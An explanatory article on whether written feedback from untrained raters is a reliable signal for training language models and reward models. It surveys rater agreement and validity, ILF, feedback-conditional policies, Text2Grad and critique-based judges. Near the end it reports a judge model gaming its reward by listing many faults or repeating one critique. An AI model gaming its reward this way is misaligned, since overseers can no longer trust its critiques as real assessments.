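# Reliability of Written Feedback from Untrained Raters as a Training Signal

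## What does it mean for written feedback to be reliable?

Written feedback is a free-text comment on a language model's output, such as "this ignores half my question" or "good, but the second date is wrong". Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, collect these comments from paid raters and users. They use the comments to train the models and the systems that judge the models' work. Many of the people who write the comments know little about the subject of the answer and have never learned to assess text. Whether a developer should rely on their comments depends on whether the comments describe the answer's qualities correctly.

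### Training from human judgement

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent but does not teach it which of several fluent answers people would want. Developers usually teach it this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which produces a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model, which is used because human raters could never read everything the language model writes during training.

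A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. If one leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The scores therefore reflect anything that regularly sways raters, whether or not it makes an option better.

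Raters can also score each response individually or write about it. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, illustrates the difference with a one-line summary of a passage on artificial intelligence. A rater might score the summary 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, or might write that it "misses the ethical concerns". Only the written comment would help someone fix the summary.

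A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is easy to guess. An eight-point preference scale could in principle carry up to three bits. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used such a scale in its early work but then reduced the answers to a binary signal for training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes training methods for still largely ignoring such gradations. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" response is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

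Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, note that a comment can locate an error, name a constraint that the response broke, or suggest a fix, and that it takes far less work than a full demonstration of the right answer. In the optimisation experiments of *LILO* (2025), a single statement in ordinary language could help more than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. Those experiments searched for options that suited a decision-maker, so the ratio may not hold for language model training. Comments also take about three times as long to produce as preference labels, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024).

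The kind of written feedback that takes the least effort is a sentence or two explaining a choice. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a rater who has picked the better response must already have identified why it is better, so writing the reason down adds little work. This is a large assumption, because a person can prefer one response without knowing why.

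Feedback that carries more information can also be wrong in more ways. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) arranges training methods along a spectrum, from those that keep the whole critique to those that compress it into one number. According to the paper, methods that keep the whole critique preserve the most information but risk teaching a model to follow critiques indiscriminately, including incorrect ones.

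### Who the raters are

"Human feedback" comes from people with very different backgrounds. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, describes two early projects. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and screened them partly on how well their judgements matched those of its researchers. About 90% had an undergraduate or master's education. Anthropic mainly recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It did not filter them on agreement, and it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model.

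Developers have since disclosed much less about their raters. Lambert reports that professional workers now produce the datasets for the most popular models, while chat applications also collect thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side choices from ordinary users.

The terms that published papers use for raters do not always show how much expertise the raters had. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called imitation learning from language feedback, reports hiring "experienced annotators" through the company Surge AI and a few lines later calls one of them a "crowd worker". *Shepherd* (2023), which presents a model built to criticise other models' answers, likewise uses both "crowd worker" and "expert annotators" for the people in its human evaluation. Both terms can be accurate, because "crowd worker" describes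 how someone got the job and "expert" describes what they know, but a reader who sees only the word "crowd" may assume the raters had no expertise.

An untrained rater here is someone trained neither in the subject being judged nor in judging it. The same person can therefore be untrained for one task and not for another. A nurse who has never rated anything is an untrained rater of a chatbot's computer code, but not of its dosage advice, because she knows that subject. Someone who has been paid to assess thousands of summaries is not an untrained rater of summaries, regardless of the platform that hired them, and their good results are weak evidence about the average user.

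### Detection, diagnosis and prescription

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the year of a treaty and receives four paragraphs with the wrong year in them. The user half remembers a different date, feels that something is off, and writes "too wordy". The user is right that the answer is bad (detection) but wrong about what is bad about it (diagnosis). The comment also implies that the model should shorten the answer (prescription), which would not correct the year.

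If the same reader had only had to choose between this answer and one with the correct year, the vague unease would have been enough to produce the right preference label. Choosing requires the reader to detect a problem, but writing a useful comment usually requires diagnosing it too. Evidence that people choose well between outputs therefore does not show that they explain well what is wrong with them.

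Writers have long suspected that readers are better at noticing a problem than at explaining or fixing it. In a 2010 list of rules for The Guardian, reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), the novelist Neil Gaiman wrote that people are almost always right when they say something doesn't work for them, and almost always wrong when they say exactly what is wrong and how to fix it. This is one author's rule of thumb and is not based on data.

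Linda Flower and colleagues distinguished detection from diagnosis in 1986, noting that a reviser may notice that a passage sounds wrong without being able to say what the problem is. In *Factors Relating to EFL Writers' Discourse Level Revision Skills*, Kobayashi and Rinnert (2001) gave 53 Japanese university students English essays with 12 planted faults of coherence, such as an ambiguous "it" or a digression. The students scored 49.1% on detection and 33.3% on correction. Undergraduates with no instruction in English writing scored 30.7% and 18.7%, while graduate students scored 67.2% and 56.5%. Students received partial credit for correction if they explained a fault without fixing it, so the gap between the two scores does not isolate diagnosis. The results do show that students often noticed faults that they did not fully correct, and that the more experienced group was better at both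 detection and correction.

Writers can also fix problems that they did not detect. In *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, Becker describes an experiment by Flower's group in which expert writers detected only 58% of the planted problems, yet 91% were gone from their finished revisions. Experts who find a text full of problems often rewrite it, which also removes faults they never identified. Novices lack that skill, and they also lack the stock of categories that would let them recognize a problem as a familiar pattern. This may be why they so readily make vague complaints about length or tone, which are categories everyone knows, although the revision studies did not test that idea.

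### Agreement and validity

Raters agree when they give the same judgement, and their judgement is valid when it is true of what they judged. Agreement is far easier to measure because it requires only a second rater, while measuring validity requires an independent way of knowing the answer.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) sets out the conventional scale, on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair". Scheurer and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on 70% of selected comparisons between summaries. If the raters chose each side equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.40, at the top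 of the "fair" range.

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong about everything. For example, two raters checking ten answers for accuracy might both accept every answer with footnotes and reject every answer without them. If five answers make false claims with invented footnotes, and the other five are correct but have no footnotes, the raters will agree every time, giving a kappa of 1, but be wrong about all ten. A third rater with the same habit would make these wrong ratings look more reliable.

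*NepPlural* (2026) used language models as raters and had them assign a "persona", such as pro-migration, to Nepali remarks about migration. The models agreed with one another, but their labels matched the human reference labels poorly. One model scored 0.49 on a measure where a human annotator scored 0.80. The models shared a tendency to assign personas to remarks that expressed none. On remarks where both human annotators had seen a persona, the same labels scored 0.83 to 0.88. Taking a majority vote did not reliably help. When the models labelled remarks in batches, the majority verdict scored 0.39, the same as the best single model.

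Human raters share errors too. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* observes that reward models often put more weight on an answer's length, or its agreement with the user, than on factual correctness. It attributes this to the models' human annotators, who cannot always judge the output accurately because of limited knowledge, limited time or ordinary cognitive bias. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many labels, but errors in a common direction accumulate.

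Asking the same person twice also can't show whether their feedback measures what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will give stable answers on every retest, even if the developer meant something else. Unstable answers are still a warning sign. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected judgements of responses one at a time and then in pairs, and the two sets conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons. Annotators probably attend to different qualities when they can see a competing answer. If so, the format of the question partly determines which faults a rater will mention.

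Some developers check agreement and accuracy separately. *Play Favorites* (2025) had an in-house team, trained on written guidelines, rate model outputs and a more expert team re-rate 210 of them. The in-house raters matched the experts 91% of the time on average, and all three raters of an output agreed 81% of the time. "Accuracy" here still means agreement with better-qualified people. That is often the best available standard for tone or clarity, but developers can check a date or a line of code directly.

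Written feedback can be wrong even on a matter of taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have the authority to decide what the model should do. Raters of the last kind arguably cannot be wrong about which answer they want, but they can still be wrong about the answer itself. For example, a rater who writes "I dislike this because it is too long" may really dislike the answer but give a false reason.

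### The identification test

Researchers can test whether a description carries information about its object even without an answer key. In an identification test, one person describes something, and a reader uses only the description to try to pick it out from several candidates. Researchers have run such tests with wines and faces, among other things.

Readers sometimes succeed by luck, so the raw success rate overstates how good the descriptions are. Suppose there are m candidates, and a share k of the descriptions truly identify their object. For the rest the reader guesses, and is right one time in m. The observed accuracy a is then

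a = k + (1 − k) / m

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Suppose a reader chooses between two candidates and is correct 64% of the time. Then k = (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.28. Out of 100 descriptions, 28 identify their object, and the reader guesses on the other 72 and gets 36 right, for a total of 64. With five candidates, the same 64% would give k = 0.55, so raw accuracies from tests with different numbers of candidates are not comparable.

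The formula treats each description as either fully informative or useless. Real descriptions often narrow the field without settling it, so k is better read as an equivalent share than as a literal count. A negative k means readers did worse than chance, which can happen by bad luck or because the descriptions misled them. Small samples make k imprecise; with only 100 trials, the 28% in the example has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 47%. k also depends on the choice of candidates, since almost any description will distinguish a poem from a tax form.

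A comment can also identify the right answer but misdescribe it. If the treaty answer with the wrong year appears beside a shorter, correct one, a reader who sees the comment "too wordy" will choose the intended answer because it is longer. The comment passes the identification test even though its diagnosis is wrong. Conversely, "the year is wrong" is the correct diagnosis, but a reader who doesn't know the year cannot use it to tell the answers apart. Passing the test therefore shows that a comment conveyed some information, but not that the comment is true.

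Someone has to compare a comment with the text to check its diagnosis. In *Explicating peer feedback quality and its impact on feedback implementation*, He and Gao (2023) define an accurate comment as one that identifies a real problem in the text and addresses it correctly. They applied this definition to 5,606 pieces of feedback that 110 Chinese graduate students with roughly intermediate English wrote on one another's English essays. The feedback's accuracy was medium, and its potential to improve the essays was low. The students had received classroom training in how to review, unlike most people who type a complaint to a chatbot.

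## How does a comment change a model?

Training changes a language model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. A comment such as "the second date is wrong" doesn't specify how to adjust them, so developers first convert it into something that training can use. They might have a model rewrite the output and then train on the rewrite, or turn the comment into positive and negative scores for particular words. Comments can also help train reward models, which is a separate route. The conversion method affects how a mistaken comment reaches the model and whether the mistake is caught first.

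### Imitation learning from language feedback

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), which Scheurer and colleagues developed between 2022 and 2024, relies on rewriting. It has five steps:

1. The model writes an output, for example a summary of a Reddit post.
2. A person comments on the output.
3. A second model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes several refinements.
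4. A selection step keeps the best refinement.
5. Developers fine-tune the original model on the refinements they kept, which means training it further on this small set of examples.

Tayal and colleagues class ILF among the early methods that train the model only on the refined output, not on the critique that led to it. A mistaken comment can therefore harm the final model only if it leads to a bad refinement and that refinement is then selected.

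The method also depends on a model that can follow comments, which few could do at the time. Scheurer and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest version produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest only 8.2%. A weak refiner often fails to apply comments, whether they are good or bad. Current models follow instructions far more reliably, so they are probably also more likely to apply mistaken comments.

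### The objective and its shortcut

Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF from a general goal. For each post c, they define an ideal distribution over summaries in which better summaries are more probable:

p\*(x | c) ∝ exp(β · R(x | c))

Here R is the quality of summary x, and a larger β concentrates the probability on the best summaries. Training should bring the model's own distribution, π, as close as possible to p\*. This amounts to maximising the average of log π(x | c) over summaries drawn from p\*.

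Nobody can draw summaries from p\* directly. ILF draws them from the comment-and-refine procedure instead, whose distribution is called q, and in principle corrects for the difference by giving each summary a weight:

w = p\*(x | c) / q(x | c)

This correction, known as importance sampling, would offer some protection against mistaken comments. Suppose raters often ask for shorter summaries when the summaries are already too short. The procedure would then produce many overly short summaries. Because q is high and p\* is low for these summaries, they would receive small weights, which would limit their influence on training.

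Computing q, however, would mean summing over every possible first draft and every possible comment. Scheurer and colleagues avoid this by treating q as constant, which implies that all the samples are equally good "due to the high quality of human feedback". The weight then depends only on quality, R, and no formula gives the quality of a summary. In its place they use a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new text incorporates the comment:

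R = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Finally, they let β grow without limit, so only the highest-scoring refinement, x\*, counts. The objective is then to maximise the average of log π(x\* | c).

These shortcuts are reasonable as long as the comments are right. If a comment is wrong, the weight no longer discounts the resulting refinements, and R rewards a refinement for following the comment. If four of five refinements ignore a mistaken comment and the fifth follows it, the selection step will tend to pick the fifth.

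### Summaries: checking that the refinement follows the comment

For the main experiment, experienced annotators commented on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. They could phrase each comment however they liked, but it had to address the summary's most important shortcoming, whether in coverage, accuracy, coherence or something else. The data and the human evaluations together cost about $40,000.

The design assumed that every summary could be improved. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal version of the work, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for not filtering out good summaries. An annotator who received a perfectly good summary still had to find fault with it, so even a skilled annotator could write a mistaken comment.

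The researchers measured each selection method by how often human evaluators preferred its pick to a refinement chosen at random from the same five. Evaluators preferred the yes-or-no check's pick 56.0% of the time, averaged over five wordings of the question, and the longest refinement 65.0% of the time. The check was therefore a weak filter for quality, which is a separate issue from whether the comments were true.

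In their 2022 work, Scheurer and colleagues wrote the comments themselves and chose refinements by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so this method picks the refinement closest in meaning to the comment. It worked well on the researchers' own comments, but on comments from many annotators it won only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance. Scheurer and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the new comments. Their own had often described what the ideal text should contain. A good refinement resembles a comment like "mention that she had already paid the deposit" more closely than one like "too vague."

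ILF also needed more comments when the annotators wrote them. It had outperformed the model that wrote the initial summaries with 100 of the researchers' comments, but did worse than that model with 100 of the annotators'. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the comments differed. If so, results from comments written by a method's inventors may not hold even for comments by experienced annotators, and they are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary users' comments.

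With all 5,000 comments, ILF did help. Evaluators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the initial drafts. Adding a reward model, trained on preference labels, to pick the best of 64 summaries raised the figure to 50.8%, about level with the human writers.

Much of the improvement in the summaries came from asking a model to try again. Evaluators preferred a refinement to the initial summary 59.4% of the time when the refiner had seen no comment, and 63.9% when it had. Selecting among five refinements raised the latter figure to 69.1%. A good refinement is therefore weak evidence that the comment behind it was correct, because the refiner might have produced it anyway.

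Crowd workers also checked whether the refinements addressed the comment's most important point. Selected refinements did so 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for refinements written without the comment, so the comments clearly influenced the result. But the refiner still missed the main point in over 40% of cases, which would have weakened the effect of mistaken comments as well as correct ones.

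### Code: discarding refinements that fail

Computer programs allow a much stronger check. Chen and colleagues applied ILF to Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 beginner programming tasks. Each task has three unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A refinement enters the training data only if it passes all three, which excludes any program that fails because a mistaken comment misled the refiner.

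The researchers also took unusual care over the comments. They gave annotators programs that had failed the tests, so nobody had to detect that something was wrong. Annotators chose a program that looked easy to fix and wrote one to four sentences explaining what was wrong and how to correct it. The instructions gave an example of a bad comment that prescribed a fix without diagnosing the problem. Annotators then fixed the program themselves. The researchers kept a comment only if the annotator's repaired program passed the tests and made limited changes, and if the researchers read the comment and agreed it was correct. This left 195 commented programs. Annotators took an average of 27 minutes per program and earned $23 for each.

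One result shows that the model used the content of the comments. Before any fine-tuning, the refiner, a 6.1-billion-parameter model called CodeGen-Mono, repaired 13.8% of the programs within ten attempts when it saw the right comment. When each program was instead paired with a comment about a different program, the figure fell to 4.0%. These shuffled comments are a crude stand-in for mistaken ones, since a real mistaken comment at least concerns the right program. The drop still shows that useless comments lead the refiner to produce fewer working programs, although under this design the broken ones do not reach the training data.

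The 4.0% also shows that a program can pass the tests despite an unrelated comment, so passing is evidence about the program rather than the comment. It doesn't prove the program is correct, because three tests can miss a bug.

The researchers then trained a refiner on 44 of the annotated tasks. It produced at least one working program for 61% of another 128 tasks, and they fine-tuned the original model on the resulting 78 programs. The fine-tuned model solved 36% of held-out tasks on a single attempt (pass@1). The original model scored 26% without fine-tuning, 22% after fine-tuning on MBPP's own reference solutions, and 33% after fine-tuning on the annotators' repaired programs. The often-quoted rise from 22% to 36% therefore compares two fine-tuned models, and ILF's gain over the original model was ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier to learn from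 than the reference solutions because they look more like programs the model would write.

The researchers also replaced the human comments with comments from InstructGPT. Training on the results gave a pass@1 of 19% when InstructGPT was given one example and 25% when it was given two, and adding more model feedback did not close the gap with human feedback. The researchers judged the model's comments less often correct, less relevant and less informative than the human ones.

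This comparison favours the human comments. The researchers had removed incorrect human comments by hand. InstructGPT wrote the refinements as well as the comments, so worse rewriting may explain some of the gap. The model dates from 2022, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved. Researchers have since used models to write most of their comments.

### The feedback-conditional policy

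ILF discards the comment once it has a refinement. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train the model on the comment itself, without a refinement. Their feedback-conditional policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained) treats a comment as a description of the output it is about. During training, the model sees a task and a comment, and learns to produce the output that received that comment. When someone later uses the model, the developer puts a favourable comment, such as "correct and clear", before the task, and the model produces the kind of output that tends to receive such comments.

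In symbols, training maximises the average of log π(o | x, c), where x is the task, o the output and c the comment. A model that learned this perfectly would follow Bayes' rule:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

The first factor is the probability that the original model would write the output, and the second is the probability that a commenter would respond to it with that comment. The result depends on how commenters behave, including their mistakes.

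Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and commenters write "correct and clear" about 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the model then produces the kind of answer that gets this comment, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The mistaken praise keeps the share below 100%.

Luo and colleagues follow this with an online stage, in which the model repeatedly answers with praise as its target, receives fresh comments and trains on them. In the idealised case, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and then 9:1, so after two rounds 90% of the answers are right. If commenters are instead misled by confident wrong answers, and praise 80% of the wrong answers but only 40% of the right ones, the odds halve with each round and only 20% of the answers are right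 after two rounds. The procedure doesn't check individual comments, so it tolerates mistakes as long as commenters praise good answers more often than bad ones, but amplifies them if commenters praise bad answers more often.

The paper requires only that comments be "non-deceptive", meaning that they follow the commenter's actual pattern of responses. This permits vague and emotional comments, and the researchers used every comment they collected. In the first stage, they did use correctness to choose which outputs received comments, taking one right and one wrong answer to each question.

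All the comments came from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, because human comments are expensive and hard to standardise. The starting model, which had 7 billion parameters, averaged 27.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average rose to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the online stage. Conventional reinforcement learning, using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%.

The trained model's output also depended on what its target comment said. On one benchmark, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when the target comment was praise, and 17.1% when the comment called its work incoherent and incomplete. Training evidently linked comments to particular kinds of output, and it would do the same with mistaken comments.

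In one experiment, casual and imprecise wording made comments only slightly less effective for training. GPT-5-nano wrote each comment in two styles, as a casual user and as a professional reviewer. Training on the user-style comments gave 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for the reviewer-style ones. But the same model wrote both in a single response, so the simulated user knew as much about the mathematics as the simulated reviewer did. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when an untrained rater fails to understand the answer.

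Even accurate comments made training unstable in one case. When the target comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more comments calling them concise, and shortened its answers further. The researchers had to remove target comments about length.

### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

A model can often correct its answer after reading a comment, but users want a good answer the first time, when there is no comment to read. Song and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewarding the model for good first and second attempts did little to improve the first. On Knights and Knaves, a type of puzzle about who is lying and who is telling the truth, 35.2% of first attempts were correct, compared with 37.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning without comments. They propose two ways to make training with comments improve the first attempt.

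The first is self-distillation. The model answers a question, x₀, reads a comment and gives a second answer, y₁. Training then adjusts the probability of giving y₁ in response to the original question, with no comment in view. The update is

A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes y₁ more likely, and A determines whether and how far to move in that direction. A is the reward for the second answer minus the average reward for the first answers. Suppose the model tries a puzzle four times and gets it right once, for an average of 0.25. A correct second answer then has A = 0.75, and training makes it more likely. An incorrect one has A = −0.25, and training makes it less likely.

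The model reads the comment before its second attempt. If a mistaken comment leads it to a wrong answer, the negative A pushes the model away from that answer. ILF, by contrast, uses unit tests to discard failed refinements, so the model doesn't learn from them. Song and colleagues show that training only on correct second answers, as ILF does for code, is a special case of their method and performs worse.

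They compare second answers with first answers so that the model can learn from its best corrections. If good comments make all four second answers correct, comparing them with one another gives A = 0 for each, and the model learns nothing from them.

The reward protects against harmful comments only to the extent that it is accurate. A program can check the answers to puzzles and mathematics problems. In the creative writing experiments, however, a language model scored the stories, so a comment that made a story worse could still lead to a high reward if the model's scores favored the same qualities as the commenter.

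The second method is feedback prediction. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to predict the comment that its answer will receive. The objective is

J − λ · L

where J is the usual reward, L is the average of −log π(c | x, y), the model's error in predicting comment c on answer y to question x, and λ sets how much the prediction matters. Training this way can give the model information about what is wrong even when it almost never finds a correct answer to be rewarded for.

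Here a mistaken comment becomes a training target, and no reward depends on whether it is true. The other half of the objective still rewards correct answers, so the model may keep solving problems correctly while learning to criticise answers badly, which matters if the developer later relies on its criticism. Song and colleagues also had the trained model comment on its own answers and revise them for up to five rounds, and a habit of mistaken criticism would carry over into those comments. The balance between the two halves may also matter. When Luo and colleagues used their brief comments for critique fine-tuning, which trains a model to write critiques, the model's average mathematics score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

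On Knights and Knaves, self-distillation reached 80.2% and feedback prediction 88.0%. Gains in mathematics were smaller. On one benchmark, self-distillation reached 54.8% and feedback prediction 56.7%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Replacing each comment with only "correct" or "incorrect" generally gave worse results, so the content of the comments mattered. A model with 235 billion parameters wrote all the comments for a learner with 8 billion, which is closer to an expert tutoring a novice than to a member of the public assessing a chatbot.

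### Text2Grad

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, convert a comment into scores for the particular words it concerns. An annotator, usually GPT-4o, writes a comment and marks the passages it praises or criticises. Each token, a word or piece of a word, receives a score δ of +1 in a praised passage, −1 in a criticised one and 0 elsewhere. In simplified form, the update is

Σ δₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

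which makes praised tokens more likely and criticised tokens less likely. The researchers then train a reward model to write comments and mark passages in the same way, so that it can judge new outputs throughout training.

With this method, a false comment directly affects what the model learns. If the annotator calls a correct date wrong, the tokens of that date receive −1, and training makes the model less likely to write the correct date. No later step checks whether the whole answer improved. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits how much training can change it, but the penalty does not distinguish true comments from false ones.

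A true comment can also be attached to the wrong words, especially when the fault is an omission. In one of the paper's examples, the comment says that a summary leaves out a writer's worry about manuscript rejection. An omission has no words to mark, and the example lists "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor passages, so the penalty falls on words the summary did include. A user who complains that an answer "ignores half my question" would create the same problem.

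Wang and colleagues warn that scores with the wrong sign corrupt training, whereas missed passages only slow it. Of the tokens that their reward model marked as bad, GPT-4o also marked 46% as bad on a dataset of general questions and 84% on code. GPT-4o had left some of the remaining tokens neutral rather than marking them as good. Human checkers found the labels accurate in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

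The paper includes a small test with human comments on the summaries dataset that Scheurer and colleagues built. Training on the human comments gave a score of 0.286 for overlap with human-written reference summaries, compared with 0.291 for GPT-4o's comments and 0.262 for reinforcement learning with a single score per summary. Human comments worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's on this measure, though it may not reflect factual errors.

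In the main experiments of all three newer papers, models wrote the comments. The experiments show that training can make use of written feedback from a capable commenter, but not how well the methods would work with comments from a person who misunderstands the answer. Tayal and colleagues expect the bottleneck to shift from producing feedback to verifying it, a step that the feedback-conditional policy and Text2Grad largely omit.

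### One comment, right and wrong

One program in Chen and colleagues' paper is meant to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. It sorts the list from low to high and adds the first three numbers. Given 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 7, it correctly returns 37. But it never removes zero or negative numbers, so it fails on lists that contain them. According to the comment, the program finds the three smallest numbers rather than the three smallest positive ones, and needs to disregard negatives and zero.

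In ILF, the refiner uses this comment to add a line that removes zeros and negative numbers. The new program passes the tests, and the original model trains on it.

Suppose the annotator had instead written that the program sorts the list in the wrong order. A refiner that followed this comment would reverse the order and add up the three largest numbers. The program would then return 150 instead of 37 for the example list and fail its test, and the developer would lose only the cost of the comment. If the refiner ignored the comment and corrected the handling of negative numbers, the program would pass and the model would learn from it, even though the comment was wrong.

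The feedback-conditional policy learns directly from the comment, without a refiner or any tests of the comment. If the comment is right, the model learns to associate programs that skip the check for positive numbers with complaints about negatives and zero. When it is later asked for a program that would earn the comment "correct, and handles negative numbers", it is more likely to include the check.

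The wrong comment trains the model to associate a correct low-to-high sort with a complaint about sorting. When the model is later asked for a program that would earn praise for its sorting, it is slightly more likely to sort from high to low and therefore add up the wrong numbers. One such comment among thousands of accurate ones would have little effect, but the mistake would matter if many commenters made it.

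## How are human critiques used to train and assist the judges of model output?

Developers can also use comments to train the reward models that score a language model's outputs. A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives its verdict. For example, it might write that the second of two responses gets a date wrong, and then choose the first. If developers train a reward model on human critiques, mistakes in those critiques can affect every score it later gives. Developers also give people a model's critiques to help them find faults they would otherwise miss.

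### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Developers usually train generative reward models on preference labels. The judge gets a reward of 1 if it chooses the response that people preferred and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of its critique. This kind of reward works well in mathematics, where a problem has so many possible answers that faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right one. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guesses is rewarded half the time.

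Suppose a judge identifies the decisive difference between the responses in 50 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 50. It reaches the right verdict on about 75 pairs, but in about a third of those, its critique misses that difference.

The judge writes several assessments of each pair (eight in the studies below), and training then makes every word of the above-average ones more likely, including any criticism of a fault that doesn't exist.

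*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and picks the first because it is better structured. The human critique also favours the first answer, but because the second is inaccurate, for example in blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. A reward based only on the verdict would give the judge full credit despite this disagreement.

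One study measured how often judges reach a correct verdict but give a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences in writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one, and a critique counted as flawed if the two had too little in common. Critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, an open model trained as a judge on verdicts alone. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

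A judge's critique counts as "flawed" here if it differs from the human critique, even if it is true. For example, if a response has two serious faults and the annotator names one while the judge names the other, the judge's critique counts as flawed. If the annotator and the judge make the same mistake, the judge's critique counts as sound.

### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

To reward good critiques, developers need an automatic way to recognise them. The simplest is to ask another model whether a critique is correct. Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini's verdict matched their label on 24 of the 49, no better than chance. When it compared each critique with the human critique of the same pair, its verdict matched on 42. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's matches from 36 to 45.

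This is some evidence that the human critiques were mostly right, because if they had often named the wrong fault, a critique's resemblance to them would have been a poor guide to whether it was correct. But the sample is small, so the 95% interval for 42 out of 49 is wide, from about 73% to 93%. The samples also included the human critiques, and a labeller who had read one would be inclined to mark any critique that agreed with it as correct.

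The researchers' method, RM-NLHF, turns this comparison into a reward. GPT-5-mini first picks out the core arguments in both critiques, meaning the reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts. GPT-5-mini then counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response, so praising response A for its detail does not match praising response B for its detail. The score combines two fractions:

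precision = matches / core arguments in the judge's critique

recall = matches / core arguments in the human critique

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human critique makes two core arguments and the judge makes three. If two of them match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If only one matches, F1 is 0.4. A critique earns a bonus if its F1 is above 0.5. The full reward is:

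- R = −1 if the output is in the wrong format
- R = 0 if the verdict is wrong
- R = 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or lower
- R = 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A judge that reaches the wrong verdict gets no bonus, however closely its critique resembles the human one. The researchers chose this rule because critiques that led to wrong verdicts rarely resembled the human critique. When they rewarded those critiques too, the judge became less accurate.

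The judge sometimes earned the bonus without writing better critiques. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it learned to list many faults, some of which were bound to match. When they rewarded F1, it learned over long training runs to repeat the same critique, so they told GPT-5-mini to score repetitive critiques as zero.

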